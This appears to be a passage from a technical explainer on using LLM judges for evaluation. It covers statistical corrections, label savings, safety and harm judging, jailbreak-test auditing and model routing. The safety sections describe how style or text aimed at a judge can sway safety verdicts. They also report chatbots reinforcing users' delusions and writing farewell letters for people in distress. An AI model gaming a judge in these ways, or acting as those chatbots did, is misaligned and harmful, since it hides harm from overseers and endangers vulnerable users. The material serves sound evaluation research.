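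In biology, Gemma 3 was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. These are the differences that each method reported with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Gemma 3 minus Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
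| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction was further from the truth than the raw score. Mistral Large recognised 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, so it treated Gemma unfairly, and no error rate measured on Qwen could reveal that. The algebra makes matters worse. When both models share the same q₀ and q₁, the specificity cancels out of the difference, leaving

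corrected difference = raw difference / J.

When J is between 0 and 1, the shared correction always makes the raw difference larger and never changes its sign. Mistral Large's J on Qwen's answers was 0.38, so the correction took a difference that already had the wrong sign and multiplied it by about 2.6. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the correction similarly widened the difference from −11.5 points to −21.8.

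Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but produced an interval more than 100 points wide, because the judge's J on Gemma 3's answers was only 0.09. PPI++ used the same total number of labels as the shared correction and got the direction of the difference right, but it overstated the size, and the true value fell just outside its interval.

Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model before sharing a calibration set, and treating a clear difference as a warning. This check would have worked in biology, where J differed by 0.29. It would not have been enough in mathematics, where the two models were only 0.3 points apart and the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with Mistral Large and by 5.7 with Gemma 4 31B, and both intervals excluded zero. When two models are nearly level, even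 a small mismatch in error rates can produce a false winner.

The difference between two models' raw scores can also be right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large estimated the two models' accuracies at 72% and 70%. These were more than double the true values of 33% and 31%, but the difference between them was almost exactly correct.

These judges had a harder task than most because they couldn't see the final answers. A good modern judge with a reference answer would probably have a much higher J. But in any subject, if a company corrects two models' scores using the judge's error rates on only one of them, any bias against the other will distort the comparison.

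### How many labels a judge can save

Even with fresh labels and the best weight, PPI++ only reduced the margin in our example from 5.5 points to 4.7. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that we should expect such modest savings whenever the judge is no better than the model it is grading. In that case, adding the judge's verdicts helps no more than doubling the number of labels would.

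The argument has two steps. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Dorner and colleagues first prove that however many answers the judge grades, it can multiply the value of the human labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²).

A correlation ρ of 0.5 makes 100 labels worth at most 133. The second step limits ρ. If the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are, then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most double what the labels are worth.

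For example, if a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and a judge's verdicts are also right for 90, the most useful such judge catches all ten wrong answers and mistakenly fails ten right ones. Half of the 20 answers it fails are therefore correct, and people still have to find out which. Here ρ² is 0.44, and 100 labels combined with the judge's verdicts give an estimate as precise as at most 180 labels would alone. A judge that passes five wrong answers and fails five right ones is right just as often, but ρ² drops to 0.20 and the 100 labels are then equivalent to only about 125.

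Agreement is therefore a poor guide to how much a judge can save. A judge that passed 90% of this model's answers at random would agree with the truth 82% of the time and have the right average, yet it would save nothing. High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking either. A judge that agrees with the truth 90% of the time can score one model up to 10 points too high and another up to 10 points too low, so without further information, only models more than 20 points apart are sure to be ranked correctly. Dorner and colleagues also describe a case in which a judge reverses the ranking completely. This happens when the judge marks yes-or-no answers against its own, and every model it grades gets right everything the judge does and more. The judge then marks a model wrong on every extra question it gets right, so better models receive lower scores.

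In tests of this limit on MMLU and MT-Bench, judges multiplied the value of labels by less than two in almost every case, and on MMLU often by much less. The exception was when leading models graded the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a plain verdict helped a little, and raised the multiplier slightly above two when Llama 3.1 405B graded the somewhat weaker Llama 3 70B.

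That exception points to the most important premise, that the judge errs at least as often as the model. If the judge makes only a tenth as many mistakes, the limit for PPI rises from 2 to 20. A company might expect that when it uses the strongest available model to judge whether a cheap one is good enough, but not when it uses an older model to test its newest. Judging can also be easier than answering, for example when the judge is given the returns policy or a trusted solution. But a higher limit doesn't guarantee a larger saving. The shop's first judge made half as many mistakes as the model it graded, which raises the limit to 4, but with that judge the labels were still worth at most 1.9 times their number.

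The theorem also covers only unbiased estimates. Unell and colleagues argue that with very few labels, accepting a small bias to reduce random error can be better, although their own method estimates a judge's reliability rather than a model's quality.

Finally, the theorem assumes that people label a random sample. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested using the judge's scores to help choose the sample. They sorted all the answers into ten groups by score, labelled the same proportion of each group, and averaged the human labels, weighting each group by its size. The judge's scores never enter the final average, so they can't bias it. With this sampling, the best fixed PPI-type correction reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5% in the main tests. Answers in the same group already have similar scores, so a correction based on those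 scores can add little. Dorner and colleagues found that, for frontier models, combining PPI with stratified sampling also rarely improved on stratified sampling alone by more than a factor of two.

This is probably the best place to start for a team with graded scores, since it needs no formula beyond a weighted average. More elaborate versions are less dependable. On one dataset, Liu and colleagues used a first batch of labels to decide which groups needed more. This reduced the error for 17 of 19 systems, but the resulting 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. On human preference data, the same approach helped in one of eight cases.

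### Reporting a judged score

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics. Researchers who do test for significance often test the judge's raw scores, after showing that the judge agrees closely with people on kappa or a similar measure. In Arawjo's simulations, that practice produced false findings. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect", perhaps because a small bias can look statistically significant when the judge has little random error.

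Arawjo suggests using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4, and rejecting it below 0.2. By Dorner and colleagues' formula, a judge with a ρ² of 0.4 makes each label worth at most 1.67 labels, and one with a ρ² of 0.2 makes it worth at most 1.25. The judge in our example, at 0.34, falls between the two thresholds. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), which studied judges' ratings of occupational tasks, also found only a small gain from adding them to human ratings. It points out that a correction can bring the average error close to zero even if the judge contributes no information, so an unbiased result doesn't show that the judge is useful.

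The number of human labels needed depends on their purpose. Arawjo's software does not report statistics with fewer than 15. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found corrections unstable below 200, but it was estimating regression coefficients, which is harder than estimating an average. The shop should fix the number in advance. If the staff keep labelling until the interval looks narrow enough, an ordinary 95% interval no longer has a 95% chance of being right. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) offers intervals that remain valid when labelling stops this way.

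Fiedler's checklist for reports asks for the corrected estimate and the method behind it, the size and origin of the calibration set, the judge's error rates, and an interval with an explanation of what it covers. For the shop, all of that fits in a paragraph:

> The cheap model sent 1,200 replies in March. Staff graded a random sample of 200, a size we chose in advance, and passed 164. The judge passed 151 of those 164 replies and 11 of the 36 that staff failed. It passed 78% of the other 1,000. Using PPI++, we estimate that 81% of all replies were correct (95% interval: 76% to 85%). The interval accounts for sampling error, but not for staff mistakes or changes in the judge's verdicts between runs.

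The counts matter because they show how little the shop knows about some of the judge's errors. The judge's specificity of 69%, for example, is based on only 36 replies.

A comparison of two models should report the same figures for each, an interval for the difference, and whether they shared a calibration set. Both models should answer the same questions, and the calculation should pair their answers by question so that questions hard for both don't add noise to the difference. If the judge is much worse at grading one of the models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than picking whichever method gives the most welcome answer.

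## Judging whether an output is harmful

The shop's 200 labels included 36 bad replies, enough for a rough idea of what its judge misses. Harmful replies are usually much rarer than unhelpful ones. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing none, in which case the staff would learn nothing about how well the judge recognises harm.

When harm is rare, false alarms can also outnumber the real cases. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a system at Anthropic that has Claude assess each conversation right after it responds. On Claude Fable 5, it flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger judge flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Suppose a million conversations include 1,000 harmful ones. At these rates, the system would flag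 780 of the harmful conversations and 9,990 of the harmless ones, so 93% of its flags would be false alarms. Without a correction, the share flagged would be almost 11 times the true rate of harm. (The 78% measures agreement with another model, so the share of real harm that the system catches could be higher or lower.)

The two kinds of mistake also differ in cost. On the help desk, wrongly passing a reply and wrongly failing one do similar damage. With harm, a miss may leave someone injured, while a false alarm may only take up a few minutes of a reviewer's time. If a miss costs k times as much as a false alarm, it pays to flag any reply whose probability of being harmful is above

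1 / (1 + k).

With k = 49, the threshold is 2%. A judge set up this way flags many harmless replies by design. That suits a search for dangerous cases, but the share of replies it flags is a very poor estimate of how often a model gives harmful ones. False alarms also matter more if they block legitimate requests instead of going to a reviewer.

Finally, somebody has to decide what counts as harm. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation by whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. This covers people who want something harmful and people who mean no harm but whose requests carry a risk, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. A company that runs a service for nurses might want the model to answer that question fully, while one that runs a homework app for children might want it to suggest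 asking an adult. Because the right reply can depend on the service, a judge's error rate means little until the company has written down its policy.

### Four questions about one reply

Suppose a man tells a chatbot over several messages that he has lost his job, hardly sleeps and has given his dog to a neighbour. He then asks for a short story in which a character writes a goodbye letter to his sister. The chatbot says it is worried about him and gives him the number of a crisis line. Then it writes the story, including the letter, without mentioning any way of dying.

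| Question for the judge | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Did the model refuse? | No. It wrote what he asked for. |
| Does the reply break the company's policy? | No, if the policy allows fiction about suicide and forbids only encouragement and instructions. |
| Would the reply help someone do harm? | Slightly. It contains no instructions, but he could use the letter as his own. |
| Did the model behave badly over the conversation? | Yes. It noticed his distress and still treated the letter as a writing task. |

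A company could report this reply as a failure or a success without any judge making a mistake. Such replies are not unusual. Axios (2026) reports in *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly occur together in tests by Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. A model may urge someone to seek support and still supply the material they wanted.

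Refusal is the easiest thing to check, but a poor measure of harm. A model may refuse a harmless request, such as helping a novelist with a sad scene, or agree to a dangerous one but produce nonsense. Zhang and colleagues' system therefore records whether Claude refused separately from whether the request was potentially harmful.

For the policy question, the judge needs the policy in its prompt, just as the shop's judge needed the returns policy. If the company tightens its rules, its reported violation rate will rise even if the model's replies stay the same. Two companies' violation rates are comparable only if both used the same rules.

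It can be much harder to decide whether a reply would help someone do harm, because the judge has to know whether the information is correct. Dangerous-sounding instructions that don't work may look the same to a judge as instructions that do. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of safety judges, cites research in which many apparently harmful answers turned out to be invented or practically useless. The audit's own labels don't show whether a reply would help someone do harm, because its labellers counted a reply as harmful if the model at least partly complied with the request, even if the information was wrong.

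Judging behaviour requires the whole conversation. Someone who saw only the man's last message and the story might find nothing wrong with the reply. The job, the sleep and the dog appear only in earlier messages, so a judge that grades each exchange separately would miss them.

### Checking the judge against people

Because harm is rare, researchers usually add extra harmful replies to the sample that people label. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade replies to harmful requests, judging separately whether the model declined and whether it gave harmful content that someone could use. A person then labelled 185 of the replies (75 in English, 55 in Chinese and 55 in a mixture of languages) without seeing the judge's verdicts. This sample deliberately included a disproportionate number of unsafe replies. Kappa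 for unsafe content was 0.86, well above most values we have seen for judgments of quality.

A second judge agreed with Claude on 95.2% of verdicts about unsafe content, but kappa was only 0.67. The two judges flagged almost the same number of replies, so these figures imply that each flagged about 8%, with about 5.5% flagged by both and another 4.8% by only one. The judges therefore agreed on little more than half of the replies that at least one of them considered unsafe.

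Kappa depends on how common harmful replies are, and the person's sample had more of them, so these figures don't mean that Claude agreed better with the person than with the other judge. A judge that correctly labels 93% of harmful replies and 93% of harmless ones has a kappa of 0.86 if half the replies are harmful, but 0.64 if 8% are. A check on a sample with extra harmful replies can therefore make a judge look more reliable than it will be on ordinary traffic.

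Two other checks suggest that GPT-4o is stricter than people. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), people and GPT-4o graded the same 300 replies, 30 in each of ten languages. People called 136 unsafe and GPT-4o called 150. These totals don't show how often the two disagreed on individual replies. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) compared GPT-4o with people on 152 samples. GPT-4o and people agreed on 98.2% of the safe labels, but GPT-4o applied a significantly stricter standard for calling a reply unsafe.

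Human labels are a weak standard in some areas. AI companies now employ psychologists and psychiatrists to rate how safely chatbots handle mental health, but these experts rarely agree on what is safe, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026). *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) recommends that developers keep the disagreement in their data instead of reducing it to a consensus, though a company still has to choose what its model will do.

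### Judges in adversarial tests

Two projects from 2024 shaped how researchers test for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safety training. HarmBench supplied a standard set of harmful requests and a trained judge that marks each reply as harmful or harmless. StrongREJECT scores replies from 0 to 1 and was designed to avoid counting "empty jailbreaks", in which a model goes along with a request but produces nothing useful. Judges like these let researchers grade far more replies than people could read, and in the original checks they generally agreed well with human raters.

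*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested whether that agreement holds when someone is trying to make the model misbehave. It collected replies from four open models to 100 HarmBench requests, sent both plainly and with several kinds of attack. People labelled 6,642 of the replies on a five-point scale from outright refusal to full compliance, with 3 or more counting as harmful. The paper compared their labels with the verdicts of four specialised safety judges, including HarmBench's own. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were on average only slightly more accurate than chance. Even on the 41 requests that were easiest to judge, their average accuracy was 70%.

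The result is less general than the title suggests. To save labour, people labelled only replies that the StrongREJECT judge had already flagged, so every reply they labelled harmless was one that StrongREJECT had got wrong. The sample left out the many plain refusals, which any judge would get right, so the four judges' accuracy on all replies would have been far higher than 50%. These judges were also older and mostly much smaller than the models that companies now use for grading.

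But flagged replies determine the result of a jailbreaking test, which usually reports the share of requests for which the judge flagged at least one reply. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies at random. If a tester collects 100 harmless replies to one request, the judge has a 63% chance of flagging at least one, and the test will record a success. An attack that produces more replies can therefore seem more dangerous without producing more harm. When the audit multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of flagged replies that people also found harmful, the attack that had looked strongest in one comparison became the weakest. This correction can only lower a success rate, because nobody had checked the unflagged replies for harm.

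Using several judges didn't solve the problem. On some requests the four judges were almost unanimous and still disagreed with people, as Kohli found with larger panels on a different task. Reliability also varied with the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that how much judges agree with each other varies in a similar way. A company that cares most about one kind of harm should check its judge on that kind, because a judge that does well on explicit violence may do badly on subtle propaganda.

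### How far the harm rate moves

Changing the judge can change the harm rate even if every reply stays the same. In the ten-language study, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 each graded the same set of about 3,150 replies by Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o called 417 of them unsafe (about 13%) and Haiku called 478 unsafe (about 15%). In English their counts were almost identical, at 9 and 8 out of about 315 replies. In Korean, GPT-4o called 34 replies unsafe and Haiku called 49, or 44% more.

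Whether this matters depends on the size of the difference the company wants to measure. Both judges marked far more of Llama's replies as unsafe in Swahili (129 and 133) than in English (9 and 8), so no sensible choice of judge would reverse that finding. But a change of judge alone could produce a rise of 2 points.

Safety verdicts also depend on the kind of judge. In *Dialectics of Alignment*, GPT-4o agreed with two other general models on over 90% of verdicts on average, but with Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify unsafe content, on only 84.1%. Keyword rules are worse than either kind of model. The rule tried in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* labelled fewer than 1% of replies unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones.

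The style of a reply can strongly affect how it is judged too. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites work from 2025 and earlier in which small changes in style or tone led judges to miss substantially more harm or greatly shifted their preferences. A model could therefore get a lower harm rate by sounding more careful, even if its replies were just as harmful. Text written to sway a judge can also change its verdict.

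The wording of a request can also change what the model does. A model may refuse one version of a harmful request and answer another, and the resulting change in the harm rate is real. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* argues that tests with one standard wording per request understate this effect. Its judge also rated whether each reworded request kept the original intent. Without that step, a model might appear less safe on the new wording only because the request had become more harmful, or safer only because it had become harmless.

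### Fifty thousand simulated conversations

In August 2026, Transluce published a study of how chatbots respond to people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. It tested 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026 by eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek. Language models played 157 users, many of them designed as difficult cases, and held more than 50,000 conversations with the chatbots, totaling over a million messages. Simulating the users let Transluce test every model with the same users and avoid testing on people in crisis.

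To make the simulated users more realistic, OpenAI and Anthropic looked for patterns in their customers' chats and gave Transluce anonymised descriptions, but not the conversations themselves. The rate at which simulated conversations go wrong still can't be taken as the rate for real ones, because the study deliberately included so many hard cases.

Automated judges graded the conversations for 14 separate behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion or helping the user reach human support. Over 30 clinical experts helped define and validate the behaviours. Half have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, but the rest, such as writing fiction that may be about the user's own suicide, are less clear-cut. Because the judges grade each behaviour separately, the chatbot in our example gets credit for the crisis line and a mark against it for the letter.

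Transluce checked the judges and the simulated users with human labelling, automated diagnostics and the anonymised data from OpenAI and Anthropic. The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they directed users to human support more often than older models did. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

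Judge error is very unlikely to explain a difference that large. If the newer models' true rates were as high as the best older model's 69%, the judges would have had to miss about half of the cases for the worst new model and 97% for the best, while catching nearly all of them for the older models. The judges could still have missed somewhat more cases for the newer models, since these models more often add expressions of concern that might make a judge lenient. Small differences between the newest models are also less reliable. The study averaged about 650 conversations per variant, so a rate of 2% could represent as few as 13 conversations.

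The remaining problems mostly arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models would still write fiction that seemed to be about the user's own death, or help with farewell notes to relatives. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that models "aren't great at detecting" distress in such requests. A test that checked only for encouragement or instructions would have missed most of these problems.

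Transluce tested the older models only through developer APIs, because the consumer apps no longer offer them. The apps may have had other safeguards, so the figures for GPT-4o don't show exactly what its users experienced. For the models Transluce could test both ways, the apps were not generally safer than the APIs, apart from showing banners with sources of help.

The study's independence also has some limits. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted personal donations. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves, and its funders have no editorial control. It has also released the transcripts, the rubrics and more than a million judging results, so other researchers can have people or a different judge regrade the same conversations.

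## Choosing a model before it answers

The shop can see from grades on old replies how often each model has been right. Before either model answers a new message, a router must use those grades to predict how likely each is to answer it correctly, and then weigh that prediction against the price.

### The routing objective

Urso, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble Routing for Prompt-Adaptive Cost-Aware LLM Inference*, give each model a score and pick the model with the highest:

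αp + (1 − α)(1 − c).

Here p is the estimated probability that the model will answer this query correctly. The cost c is the model's average cost per query divided by that of the most expensive model, so it is at most 1. The operator sets α, between 0 and 1, according to how much quality matters compared with cost.

Take the customer with the broken lamp. Suppose the router gives the cheap model a 0.70 chance of answering her correctly and the strong model a 0.95 chance, and the cheap model costs a tenth as much. The scores are

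cheap: 0.70α + 0.9(1 − α) = 0.9 − 0.2α

strong: 0.95α + 0(1 − α) = 0.95α.

At α = 0.5, the cheap model scores 0.80 and the strong model 0.475. At α = 0.9, the cheap model scores 0.72 and the strong model 0.855. Their scores are equal at α = 0.9/1.15, or about 0.78.

An α of 0.78 is easier to interpret through the ratio α/(1 − α), which is the value of a correct answer measured in calls to the most expensive model. Here the strong model adds 0.25 of a correct answer and costs an extra 0.9 of a call, so it is worth using if a correct answer is worth more than 0.9/0.25 = 3.6 calls. In the earlier example with 100 questions, moving all the traffic to the strong model cost 75 units, or 7.5 calls, per additional correct answer. A shop that values a correct answer at 5 calls should therefore use the strong model for this customer but not for all its traffic.

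Because c is relative to the most expensive model, the shop may have to change α when it changes its models. If it added one that cost ten times as much as its strong model, the costs of the two old models would fall to 0.01 and 0.1, and the choice between them would switch at α = 0.26. With α still at 0.5, the lamp question would go to the strong model instead of the cheap one.

*Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent rule, which picks the model with the lowest (1 − p) + λc. The paper proves that no other rule makes fewer mistakes on the same average budget, provided the probabilities p are right.

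A router relies on estimates of how likely each model is to succeed, and these can be right on average but useless for choosing between models. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) gives the example of a router that can't tell queries apart. For every query it predicts a 90% chance of success for the cheap model and 99% for the strong one, and both figures are accurate on average. To reach 98% accuracy overall, it must still send 89% of queries to the strong model, chosen more or less at random. Even if the strong model costs 25 times as much, this saves only 11% compared with using it for every query. Routing saves much more than this only if the router can tell which queries the cheap model will get right.

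A good average can also hide a serious failure. In another example from Elbakoury and colleagues, a cheap model answers 99% of queries correctly but fails on every question about one kind of drug interaction. A router that sends it every query still meets a target of 99% accuracy. They suggest setting a minimum quality for each group of queries that matters, or always sending such questions to the strong model.

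### What each kind of router needs

Some routers use only hand-written rules. The shop could send the strong model every message that is over 200 words or mentions a lawyer. Moslem and Kelleher list text length, rare words, idioms and complicated syntax among the signs of difficulty that rules can use. Rules need no training data and are easy to inspect, but they are crude. The cheap model got the lamp question wrong even though the question is short and plainly worded.

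A nearest-neighbour router uses each model's success rate on similar past queries as its p. A small model turns each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and the router finds the stored queries whose embeddings are closest to the new one's. If the cheap model answered 14 of the 20 closest queries correctly, its p is 0.70. The router needs no training beyond the embedding model, but it does need a grade for each model's answer to every stored query.

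A company's logs don't contain grades for every model on each question, because each customer got an answer from only one model. The logs can also be misleading. If the company already sends hard questions to its strong model, that model's success rate in the logs will be lower than it would be on ordinary questions. Moslem and Kelleher describe a 2025 method that trains a router on such logs and corrects for how the company chose its models.

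Trained classifiers learn a formula for p from graded queries. The formula can be a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, or a small language model such as BERT with its weights adjusted for the task. The larger versions need many examples. A classifier with a separate output for each model also needs retraining whenever the shop adds a model. Urso and colleagues combine this approach with similarity. Their router measures how close a query is to each of several clusters of past queries, and a small classifier for each model turns those measurements into p.

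Matrix factorisation comes from recommendation systems, which predict how someone would rate a film from a table of ratings that is mostly empty. In routing, the table has a row for each model and a column for each query. The method gives every model and every query a short list of numbers and combines the two lists into a score. Suppose the strong model's numbers are (3, 2) and the cheap model's are (1, 2). A query with the numbers (1, 0) gives scores of 3 and 1, which the Bradley–Terry formula turns into an 88% chance that the strong model wins. A query with (0, 1) gives both models a score of 2, so the chance is 50%. Training adjusts the numbers to fit the known results as well as possible. It can use comparisons in which each query went to only two of many models, as in Chatbot Arena votes.

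A developer can also ask a language model to choose which model should answer. If the prompt describes the available models, the developer needs no graded queries, but the choice can only be as good as the descriptions. ICL-Router, one of the systems in Moslem and Kelleher's survey, gives its language model a compact profile of each candidate's results on a set of test queries and trains it to predict which candidates will succeed. To add a candidate, the developer only has to run it on those queries.

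All these routers must read the customer's message, which is a privacy risk if another company runs the router. In *Privacy-Preserving LLMs Routing*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a router that works on encrypted queries. Encryption can make a small model like BERT more than 60 times slower, but their design ran about 20 times as fast as a straightforward encrypted router.

### RouteLLM

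Later work uses RouteLLM (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) for comparison more often than any other system. In the paper, it chose between GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B, an open model that cost about a hundredth as much. RouteLLM estimates the strong model's chance of winning a comparison with the weak one, rather than a p for each model, and picks the strong model if this chance reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold sends more queries to the weak model.

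The training data started with votes from Chatbot Arena. Ong and colleagues removed very short prompts, which left about 65,000 comparisons between 64 models. Because a typical pair of models accounted for less than 0.1% of these comparisons, they sorted the models into ten tiers by leaderboard score, counting the top two tiers as strong and the third as weak. They trained the routers on the queries and the winners, leaving out the answers.

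There were still few comparisons between strong and weak models, so the researchers added about 120,000 judged by a language model. They took queries that already had GPT-4 answers in a public dataset, had Mixtral answer them too, and had GPT-4 pick the better answer. The whole set cost about $700, or 0.6 cents per label.

They tried four router designs. The first, similarity-weighted ranking, fits a new Bradley–Terry model for each incoming query, counting votes on very similar queries about ten times as much as votes on unrelated ones. The others were matrix factorisation, a BERT classifier, and Llama 3 8B, a small language model trained to output the probability of a win. The table shows the share of queries each router had to send to GPT-4 to recover 80% of the quality difference between the two models. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

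| Router | MT-Bench, votes only | MT-Bench, votes and judge | GSM8K, votes only | GSM8K, votes and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 78% | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| Similarity-weighted ranking | 59% | 36% | 82% | 72% |
| Matrix factorisation | 74% | 31% | 85% | 73% |
| BERT classifier | 88% | 34% | 84% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78% | 49% | 84% | 63% |

When trained on votes alone, similarity-weighted ranking and matrix factorisation both beat random choice on MT-Bench. Matrix factorisation needed GPT-4 for only 25% of queries to recover half the difference in score between the two models, compared with 49% for random choice, so its lead is larger than it looks in the table. On GSM8K, no router trained on votes alone did better than chance. Adding the judge's labels improved every design on both tests. MT-Bench is also graded by a judge, so the routers may have improved on it partly by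 learning which answers judges score highly. The gains on GSM8K were smaller, but they are better evidence that the routers learned something about difficulty from the judge's labels, because GSM8K answers are either right or wrong.

A small number of correct labels helped too. For MMLU, Ong and colleagues added about 1,500 questions with known answers, less than 2% of the training data. The routers then needed GPT-4 for 35–41% of queries to recover half the difference in quality, compared with 45–56% when trained on votes alone. Routers did better when the training queries resembled the test queries, so the shop would probably gain more from grading its own customers' messages than from a much larger public dataset.

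Without retraining, the routers also worked on MT-Bench with other pairs of models, such as Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet. They had apparently learned which queries are hard in general, not just where Mixtral falls short of GPT-4. They also cost very little to run. The matrix factorisation router handled 155 requests per second at about $3 per million requests. Similarity-weighted ranking handled 3 per second at $39 per million, which was still at most 0.4% of the cost of GPT-4's answers.

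The best-known results are less impressive when compared with their baselines. The matrix factorisation router reached 95% of GPT-4's MT-Bench score while sending GPT-4 only 13% of the queries. But Mixtral alone would have reached about 89%, so the router's score is halfway between those of the two models. The reported saving of up to 3.66 times is relative to a random router that recovers the same share of the difference between them.

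### What a router learns from a biased judge

A router's training labels depend on what the judge has to decide. *CARROT* (2025) trained RouteLLM's designs on questions with known answers and counted a win for the strong model only if it was right and the cheap model was wrong. In our 100-question example, the strong model would have 14 wins. A judge that picks the better answer will also give the strong model wins on many of the 78 questions that both models get right. If the judge prefers the strong model's wording on 70% of those, that adds about 55 wins, and the router learns that the strong model is needed on about 69 questions instead of 14.

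The shop can partly make up for this by raising the threshold. If the judge is better than chance and its error rates are the same for every query, the win rates computed from its labels are a linear function of the true win rates, as with the pass rates earlier. The router's probabilities will be wrong, but they will still rank the queries correctly. The shop can then set the threshold using a sample of correctly graded queries, and with enough training data the router will make nearly the same decisions as one trained on perfect labels.

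The damage is worse when the judge's errors depend on the kind of query. Suppose the strong model writes long replies to questions about setting up a lamp, which both models usually answer well, and short replies to questions about returns, which the cheap model often gets wrong. The strong model is needed for 10% of set-up questions and 30% of returns questions. When it is needed, a judge that favours long replies picks it 90% of the time. When it isn't needed, the judge still picks it for 50% of set-up questions and 10% of returns questions. Overall, the judge picks the strong model for 54% of set-up questions (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5) and 34% of returns questions (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1).

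A router trained on these labels will prioritize set-up questions for the strong model ahead of questions that need it more. Changing the threshold can't correct that order, and if the shop tests the router with the same judge, the results will look fine despite the error.

A judge's preference for its own style can have a similar effect. In RouteLLM's training data, GPT-4 compared its own answers with Mixtral's, so any such preference would have added wins for GPT-4, the strong model. The results on GSM8K show that the labels were useful, though they may still have been biased.

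*Meta-Router* trains a router on a mixture of accurate labels, from experts or answer keys, and cheaper ones, from crowds or judges. It uses methods from causal inference to estimate and correct the bias in the cheaper labels. This resembles prediction-powered inference, but a router needs a correction for each kind of query, because an average correction would not change the order of the set-up and returns questions.

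### Adding a model without retraining

When the shop adds a new model, it has no record of how well that model answers its customers. To deal with this, Jitkrittum and colleagues' UniRoute method first sorts a large collection of past queries into clusters by their embeddings, which requires no grades. The new model then answers a small set of queries with known answers, and its error rate in each cluster becomes its profile. For an incoming message, the router finds the nearest cluster and compares the models' error rates there, adjusted for cost.

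Suppose the shop has 100 test questions in each of three clusters, and the new model wrongly answers 25 questions about returns, 5 about delivery and 10 about set-up. The router will give the model a p of 0.75 for any question about returns. The shop can use the new model as soon as the model has answered those 300 questions.

Jitkrittum and colleagues tested the method on EmbedLLM, a collection of answers from 112 models. They set aside a third of the models and had the router choose only among those. It did almost as well as a router trained on grades for every model. A nearest-neighbour router did worse because it could learn only from the small set of graded queries, not from the large ungraded collection.

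The weakness of clusters is that the router treats all queries in a cluster alike. If "Can I return this?" and the question about the missing box are in the same cluster, they get the same p. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that the loss compared with ideal routing is limited by how far a model's chance of failing on a single query can differ from its average for the cluster. Clusters also work less well on unfamiliar queries. When the researchers built them from Chatbot Arena queries and tested them on EmbedLLM, the area under the curve of accuracy against cost was 0.529, versus 0.507 for a method that ignored the query. Describing each query by seven yes-or-no signs of difficulty instead of a full embedding raised the area to 0.545.

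The method also depends on correct grades for the new model's test answers. If a judge from the same model family grades those answers, the new model's profile will probably overstate its ability.

### Choosing a length as well as a model

A model's price and quality on a given query can vary with the length of its answer, which the discussion so far has ignored. At Anthropic's current prices, 150 tokens from Claude Fable 5.2 cost the same as 600 from Claude Sonnet 5.5, not counting the prompt. A router that bases Fable's price on a long answer may reject it as too expensive when a short answer from it would be the best value.

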